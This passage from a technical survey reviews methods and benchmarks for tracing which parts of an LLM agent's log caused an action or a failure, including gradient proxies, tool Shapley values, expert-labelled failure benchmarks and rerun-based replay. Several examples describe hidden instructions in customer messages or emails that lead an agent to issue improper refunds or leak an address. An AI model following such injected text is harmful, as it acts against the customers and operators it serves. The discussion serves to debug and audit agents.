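| With length normalisation | no | 0.370 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| With the contrastive target | yes | 0.501 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| With similarity to the question | yes | 0.571 | 0.694 | 0.668 |

Length normalisation helped two of the proxies and slightly hurt the third. The contrastive target clearly improved all three. Similarity to the question helped find the source but slightly worsened the ranking of the intermediate steps.

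The full method had the best mean reciprocal rank with every proxy, partly because it used the question and the other methods did not. Among the rows that do not use the question, which give the fairest comparison, gradients with length normalisation beat leave-one-out and ContextCite on Granite and SmolLM but did much worse on Qwen. Leave-one-out on Qwen also put the correct source first more often than the full method did (45% against 38%). However, the gradient method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, while the perturbation methods needed 41 to 64 forward passes on average.

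Incremental gain on Granite ranked the correct source first in only 0.1% of cases, but in the top three in 42%. This suggests that some irrelevant component nearly always ranked first, which a user would notice only by checking many logs.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depends on the question by changing only the question for 40 logs and keeping the logs and actions fixed. The mean reciprocal rank of the original source was 0.671 with the right question, 0.510 with a vague one and 0.355 with a different kind of question. When they scored the ranking against the correct source for the replacement question instead, the result rose to 0.695. This is good evidence that the method can separate different aspects of one action.

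### Comparison with models that read the log

An investigator could also give the log to a strong language model and ask it for the source. To compete with this approach, Liu and colleagues combine the three proxies. If all three rank the same component first, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the language model Qwen3.5-4B reads the log and chooses among the proxies' top candidates.

The combined system named the correct source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 57.1% for GPT-4.1 and 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 95% confidence intervals for the combined system (61.2 to 67.8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (57.3 to 63.6%) overlap. Much stronger models have since replaced all three models it was compared with.

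The lead also depends on the language model that settles disagreements. The three proxies agreed on only 38% of questions. When the researchers settled the rest by combining the proxies' ranks, accuracy fell to 57.2%, below Claude's. When they dropped every question that a reviewer had flagged as doubtful, the full system's lead shrank, with 70.4% accuracy against Claude's 67.9%. On the remaining questions, Claude was slightly ahead if each kind of question counted equally.

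The averages hide large differences between the kinds of question.

| Question | Combined system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 0.859 | 0.543 |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 0.416 | 0.222 |
| Where did this value come from? | 0.365 | 0.677 |
| What caused the unsafe behaviour? | 0.948 | 0.988 |

The result for values is weak mostly because the same value appears at several steps. In one log, a customer asked the agent to find their new address in their order history. A lookup at step 12 returned the ZIP code 77242, which the agent used at step 17 to update an order and at step 18 to update the account. The system attributed the ZIP code to step 17, but the correct label was step 12. In 73% of its errors on questions about values, the system chose a later mention of the right information.

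Step 17 is clearly the wrong answer to where the ZIP code entered the log. But the agent may have copied the ZIP code from step 17, the most recent place it appeared. If so, the label would penalise an answer that faithfully describes what the model read.

### Removing tools and running the agent again

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) instead measures how much each of an agent's available tools mattered for its response. The method reruns the agent with different sets of tools, so each run is something the agent could really do, unlike a log with a gap in it. It needs no access to the agent's weights. Each tool gets a Shapley value, where the value of a set of tools is the cosine similarity between embeddings of two responses, one made with only those tools and one made with all of them. A separate model produces the embeddings.

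The tests used GPT-4o-mini with up to eight tools, such as a calculator and a stock price lookup. In one test, Horovicz added four irrelevant tools to three useful ones, and the expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts. In another, removing the highest-scored tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scored tool. This second test is nearly circular because the method always includes runs with each tool removed and computes its scores from the same similarity.

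The choice of similarity measure also matters. "The total is 33" and "The total is 35" would probably have almost the same embedding, so a calculator could get a low score even if the agent gives the wrong total without it. Horovicz notes that the method does not capture the order of tool calls or the joint effect of two tools, and that it covers a single prompt and response instead of a conversation.

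It is practical only for small sets of tools because it needs so many runs. The published settings require running the agent on each set that lacks just one tool and on half of the remaining sets. That comes to about 130 runs for eight tools and more than 500,000 for 20. A user can sample fewer sets and accept noisier scores.

### A plausible source or the model's own

The log benchmarks score a method by its agreement with labels that people or language models wrote by reading the log. For A³Bench, GPT-5.6 proposed the answers and people checked them. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the questions, and Liu and colleagues found that in every flagged case another source was also plausible. The labels were made without examining the internals of the model that acted, so they record where an informed reader would say the action came from, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

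An experiment with the proxies makes this concern more serious. Some of the A³Bench logs record the actions of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, so Liu and colleagues could compare the proxies with the model that had acted. They measured how often each model would have taken the same action and how well its gradients located the labelled source. Two Granite models, with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, matched the agent's actions much less often than Qwen3.5-9B did, but their gradients located the labelled sources better.

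If the labels recorded what Qwen3.5-9B had used, its own gradients should have had an advantage, since only they depend on its weights. The result is easier to explain if the benchmark rewards reading the log well, which any capable model can do. The result doesn't prove this, because gradients are noisy and Granite's may be less so. Models trained on similar text may also rely on similar evidence, in which case a proxy model's gradients could correctly identify what another model used. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

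We can show without any measurement that a proxy's scores may not explain why an agent acted. Suppose two agents produce exactly the same log, but one cancels an order because the policy allows it, and the other because it learned in training to cancel whenever a customer sounds annoyed. A proxy receives the same text both times and returns the same scores, so it cannot be faithful to both agents. As an explanation of the acting model, a proxy method also fails the randomisation test by design, because replacing all of that model's weights with random numbers after recording the log would not change the scores.

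Liu and colleagues accept this limit, describing their task as "distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation" and warning that the recovered evidence does not establish individual responsibility. Chen and colleagues are less careful. They call their labels root causes, although the labels also come from reading the logs. They do not name the model that supplied their probabilities, so their scores may also describe a proxy.

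The labels are still useful for finding a plausible source. An auditor can use them to look for the clause of a policy that required a customer's consent, or the place where a ZIP code first appeared, because these are questions about the record. An engineer who wants to know whether the agent would have leaked an address without the hidden instruction in an email has to change the input to the model that acted, because the labels don't show what that model would have done with a different input.

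How relevant a document looks can be a poor guide to how much it affects a search agent. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. For each document the agent had read, they deleted it, ran the agent again from that point, and measured the change in its answer, its next search and the number of turns it took. They also measured how much the document alone helped a fresh reader answer the question. Across 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026.

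In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming Linda Lingle as the sixth governor didn't mention her party, so it was useless to a fresh reader. But the agent needed her name for its next search.

This result has two limits as evidence about log benchmarks. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the fresh reader at all, so there was little variation to correlate. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore used search-engine relevance scores instead, which vary much more, and the correlation was still only −0.016. More importantly, a person labelling a whole log would see the agent search for "Linda Lingle" and could work out why the passage mattered. The experiment therefore shows that a document's content is a poor guide to its effect, but it doesn't show that people who read complete logs would make the same mistake.

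### The missing controls

Liu and colleagues compare their proxies with random rankings, but not with proxies that have random weights. The second comparison would show how much of the score depends on what the proxy has learned. Some of the score may not depend on learning, because the similarity term mostly matches words in the log to words in the question, and a random network's gradients may still favour components near the end of the log.

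As in the earlier experiments with probes, testers could randomise either the whole proxy or only the layers above its learned word embeddings. If the proxy with intact embeddings found the sources nearly as well as the trained proxy, benchmark scores would mainly reflect word matching. Always naming the previous component as the source would be another simple control, and Chen and colleagues' results show that it can be hard to beat.

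These controls test whether a method uses what the proxy learned, but testing whether it is faithful to the acting model requires planted evidence. Researchers could train one agent to act on a particular phrase in tool results and another to act on the user's request, then collect logs that contain both the phrase and the request and end in the same action. A faithful method should rank the phrase first for the first agent and the request first for the second. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) planted the responsible steps in synthetic causal models. This gives a known answer but does not involve a trained language model's own reasons for acting.

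### Longer logs

Most logs in these benchmarks are fairly short. Logs in Chen and colleagues' benchmark average about 7 to 22 components, depending on the source and the kind of action, and the longest has 97. Half of the A³Bench questions concern actions with no more than 22 or 23 earlier steps. By comparison, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that an agent's log may contain dozens or even hundreds of steps.

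Leave-one-out takes more computation on longer logs, because it needs more passes and each pass covers more text. With components of 500 tokens each, the model must process about 190,000 tokens to test 20 deletions and about 20 million to test 200. Gradients need the same number of passes however long the log is, but they require keeping intermediate results in memory, and Qian and colleagues' longer cases ran out of memory. In a long log, the agent is also more likely to have repeated an order number or restated a request, and each extra copy makes the action less likely to change when any one copy is deleted.

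## Finding the step that made an agent fail

The components that most influenced a failed agent's last action may not show a developer what to fix. Suppose an agent that books travel misreads "the 12th" as "the 21st" at step 2, searches for flights on the 21st at step 3 and books one at step 6. A good attribution of the booking call might rank the search result first, because it supplied the flight number. But the run would have succeeded if the agent had read the date correctly at step 2. At step 5, the agent wrote a harmless summary that may not have influenced the booking, but the run would also have succeeded if it had instead asked the customer to confirm the date.

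Whether changing a step would have saved a failed run is a question about a run that never happened. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) therefore treat rerunning an agent with a changed step as stronger evidence than tracing how information moved through its log. Most published results on agent failures nevertheless come from people or language models reading logs.

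### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs. The logs come from multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents take turns working on one task. For 126 of the logs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents to suit the task, and these logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

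The label for each log is its earliest decisive error. A mistake is decisive if correcting it and the later actions would turn the failure into a success. Read literally, this is close to meaning the first mistake, because correcting that one and everything after it should nearly always work. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and judging what would have happened, but nobody reran the agents with the corrections to check. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion.

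Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having GPT-4o find the step. It either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows how often it named the exact step, with and without access to the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Method | Algorithm-generated, no answer | Algorithm-generated, with answer | Hand-crafted, no answer | Hand-crafted, with answer |
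|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 13.5% | 12.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 15.3% | 25.5% | 8.8% | 7.0% |
| Repeated halving | 16.6% | 24.0% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues applied the gradient method they had developed for A³Bench to the same logs without retuning it. It found the labelled step in 23.8% of the algorithm-generated logs and 15.5% of the hand-crafted ones. They compared it only with the judges that had not seen the answer, which exaggerates its lead on the algorithm-generated logs. The best judge with the answer scored slightly higher there, at 25.5%. The method got 30 of those 126 logs right and random choice would get about 24, so the difference could easily be luck. The result on hand-crafted logs is more convincing, because the method got 9 of 58 right and random choice would get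 two or three.

### Results since then

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores in *ReCast*. They also tested newer language models as judges and several specialised systems, of which CHIEF did best on Who&When. CHIEF uses a language model to build a graph of causes from the log and search backwards through it. They quote the published scores for AgenTracer because the model is not public. Its developers trained it on failures that they labelled by replaying runs and injecting faults.

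| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Three newer models, one step at a time | 29.8 to 32.3% | 17.2 to 21.3% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

ReCast passes the log through a language model with fixed weights and averages the model's internal activations over each step. A small network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then scores the steps. This classifier learned from labelled examples what a root cause tends to look like. Its scores do not measure how much a step contributed to an action, so its success provides little evidence about attribution methods.

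The same approach reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro, compared with 63.6% for the best prompted judge. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that the benchmark's labels come from replaying a run up to some point and injecting one error. This makes the labels much more reliable than an expert's reading. But ReCast trained on other runs from the same benchmark and may have learned to recognise injected errors. Its lower scores on Who&When, where the failures arose naturally, are probably a better indication of how it would perform in ordinary debugging.

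### What the log leaves out

Logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If an agent doesn't use a file, a reader can't tell whether the agent overlooked it or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the missing inputs make at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably.

The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems, including a single agent that repairs software. It records the full input to every step and includes a working copy of each system so that testers can rerun it. A language model that could browse the log identified the step labelled as the cause of failure in 17% of cases from outputs alone and in 30% from the full record. Letting it rerun the system as well raised this to 33%. The inputs therefore helped much more than the reruns, although the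 reruns tested only single steps that the model had already picked out as possible causes.

Mistakes were much harder to find when they came early. On Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% when the labelled step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early planning error may look reasonable until something fails much later. Similarly, when leave-one-out was used to explain actions, it rarely found causes several steps back.

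### More than one right answer

TraceElephant and Who&When can give different labels to the same log. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, approves it at step 6. Under the Who&When definition, the label is step 4, because correcting that step would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant labels the step where failure became inevitable. That is step 6, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. A developer could sensibly fix either agent.

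Experts disagree even when they follow the same instructions. For the MP-Bench benchmark, three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought helped cause the failure (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*). Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept it writing code first. Who&When Pro allows for some of this ambiguity by accepting several answers for some runs, according to *DeFA* (2026).

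For MP-Bench, In and colleagues ran each language model three times per log, ranked the steps by how many runs had marked them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted systems and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. They conclude that models had done badly on earlier benchmarks because those accepted only one answer, not because the models lacked ability.

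The results support only part of this. Scoring against a single label will count some reasonable answers as wrong. However, the new measure also gives partial credit, and most of the models tested were newer than GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from accepting several answers. A step marked by only one expert could be that expert's mistake. The experts wrote down a better action for every step they marked, and rerunning the systems with those actions would have shown which actions worked.

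### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around such reruns. A language model reads a failed run and names one step and a replacement action. The tester restores the environment to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue. The tester also repeats the agent's own action at the same step, in case the agent would have recovered anyway. With k continuations of each kind, the score is

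$$\text{causal repair} = \frac{\text{successes after the replacement} - \text{successes after the original action}}{k}$$

If four of five continuations succeed after the replacement and one of five succeeds after the original action, the score is 60 percentage points.

The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issued refunds and corrected stock records. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 language models scored 51.3 points. No difference between the models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair.

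This result is much more encouraging than the scores on Who&When, but the task is different because any effective repair counts, even one made long after the original mistake. In the travel example, asking the customer to confirm the date would get full marks. The score therefore measures whether a model can find a way to save the run, which is often what a developer needs, and not whether it can identify the earliest cause.

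Reruns also reveal a weakness in labels. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step matched the label 67 to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. But in the back office, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

### Resampling a step

Causal Agent Replay, which Shah released in June 2026, doesn't need anyone to suggest a better action. It tests a step by asking the same agent to decide again:

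1. Record everything the agent saw and did at each step, and define a score for the outcome, such as 1 for an improper refund and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a step and keep all earlier actions as they were.
3. Draw a new action for that step from the same model with the same input.
4. Let the agent continue to the end, making all later decisions afresh.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run.

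Language models generate text partly at random, so repeated runs may end differently. The method therefore reports a distribution of outcomes for each step, with confidence intervals. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Assume the agent decides to follow the instruction 30% of the time and always carries out its decision.

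| Resampled step | Chance of an improper refund | Fall from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Decides to refund | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Issues the refund | 1 | 0 |
| Writes the confirmation | 1 | 0 |

Looking up the order had nothing to do with the refund, but it seems to matter as much as the decision because the agent also decides again whenever the tester resamples an earlier step. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision to refund, the last step where resampling could still save the run.

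The step that the rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose that when the agent is about to issue the refund, there is a 5% chance that it won't. With 20 reruns of that step, about one would avoid the refund, which is too few to rule out an effect of zero. With 200 reruns, about ten would avoid it, and the rule would select this later step instead of the decision. A tester should therefore look at the size of each effect as well as the selected step.

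Resampling can also miss mistakes that the agent makes every time. If the model always misreads "the 12th" as "the 21st", resampling produces the same error and the step appears to have no effect, even though a correct reading would have made the run succeed. The failures Canale and Soulis used were of this kind. When they replayed the agents' own actions, the agents recovered only 3.5% of the time on average, so resampling would have had little to detect. For such failures, a tester has to force a different action.

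### When failure needs two mistakes

Suppose an agent forgets to back up a file at step 3 and deletes the original at step 6. The file is lost only because the agent made both mistakes, so if it always gets a step right on a second try, redoing either step saves the file. Each step then has an effect of 1, and the two effects add up to 2, although only one file was lost.

Shapley values avoid this double counting by averaging each step's effect over both orders in which the tester can redo the two mistaken steps. Redoing either step first saves the file, and redoing the other adds nothing, so each step averages 0.5. The table also shows the results if the agent repeats a mistake 30% of the time.

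| | Redone step is always right | Redone step is wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of redoing one step, with the other still wrong | 1 | 0.70 |
| Sum of these effects for the two steps | 2 | 1.40 |
| Effect of redoing one step, with the other redone too | 0 | 0.21 |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| Effect of redoing both steps | 1 | 0.91 |

Shah tested the method on an artificial process equivalent to the last column. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and close to zero for a third, irrelevant step.

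The single-step effects are still correct for a developer who asks whether fixing one step alone would have saved the file. For step 3 the answer is 1, and the Shapley value of 0.5 would understate what that fix can do. If either of two mistakes is enough to cause the failure, each has a single-step effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5, as in the earlier two-input example.

Shapley values also require some runs with inconsistent histories. To measure a step's effect in every combination of redone and recorded steps, the tester sometimes has to redo an early step but keep a later action as recorded. If the agent now decides against a refund, the recorded action of issuing one contradicts that decision. The agent must then continue from a history it would probably never have produced, which is the same off-distribution problem that affects partly erased photographs.

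### Side effects, cost and nondeterminism

Shah validated Causal Agent Replay only on two synthetic processes, so its accuracy on the runs of real agents is unknown.

Rerunning an agent that uses real tools is risky. Twenty reruns of an agent that emails customers could send twenty emails, and an agent that deletes a record can't delete it again unless someone restores it. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses imitation tools in the demonstrations. To rerun an agent with real tools, a developer would need a safe copy of every system the agent can change.

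The method also takes a lot of computation. Each rerun continues to the end, so with 20 reruns for each step of a 30-step log, the agent takes 9,300 new steps. Shapley values require even more, because each order of steps the tester samples needs about 600 reruns. Shah limits the computation with a fixed budget, which makes the estimates less precise.

A rerun is also informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original run. Commercial models can give different answers to identical inputs, even at settings that should remove randomness. Causal Agent Replay is designed to report how often a replayed model chooses the same action, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that its published evaluation doesn't include this figure.

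Their own experiment shows how a faulty replay can go unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored states matched the saved ones on a standard check. But the continuations differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the problem.

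The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored this position, all the differences disappeared. The experiment shows that a tester should compare an unchanged replay with the original run before drawing conclusions from a changed one. Because the final grade was the same in every case even before the correction, it doesn't show that such errors would lead a developer to blame the wrong step.

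### Can attribution diagnose a failure?

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, February 2026) claims that attribution methods "cannot be applied reliably to diagnose execution-level failures" in agents. It recommends having a language model check each log against a list of rules instead. The evidence comes mainly from 50 runs of an airline customer-service agent. GPT-5 read each log and decided whether the agent had broken any of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools or keeping track of the task's state.

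To compare this with attribution, they trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six yes-or-no labels, then used SHAP, a standard way to compute Shapley values, to score the labels. The scores explain the regression, whose only inputs were the six labels for each run, so no attribution method could have recovered the step that went wrong. The researchers did not apply attribution to the agent's actions. They also didn't measure how often the rule-checking approach found the right step, so the experiment cannot show that rule-checking is better than attribution at finding it.

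The published counts also conflict. One table lists 28 successes and 22 failures. But GPT-5 reportedly found poor state tracking in 52.6% of failures and 19.4% of successes, which is impossible with those totals. These rates fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, and the rates for the other five rules also fit totals of 19 failures and 31 successes.

If the totals are 31 successful and 19 failed runs, the agent succeeded in 6 of the 16 runs with poor state tracking (38%) and in 25 of the other 34 (74%). Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03. Of the six rules, state tracking had the strongest link to failure, but the result is no longer significant after correction for six tests. The data suggest that poor state tracking is more common in failed runs, but do not show that it caused the failures. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their results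 are mainly correlational.

Their experiment does support the narrower claim that a developer can't use scores for features of a whole run to find where that run went wrong. The results on Who&When are better evidence about attribution applied to individual steps. The gradient method clearly beat random choice on the hand-crafted logs, so its scores contained some information about the labelled mistakes. But it picked the wrong step in about 85% of those logs, so a developer would still have to check its suggestions by changing the step and running the agent again.
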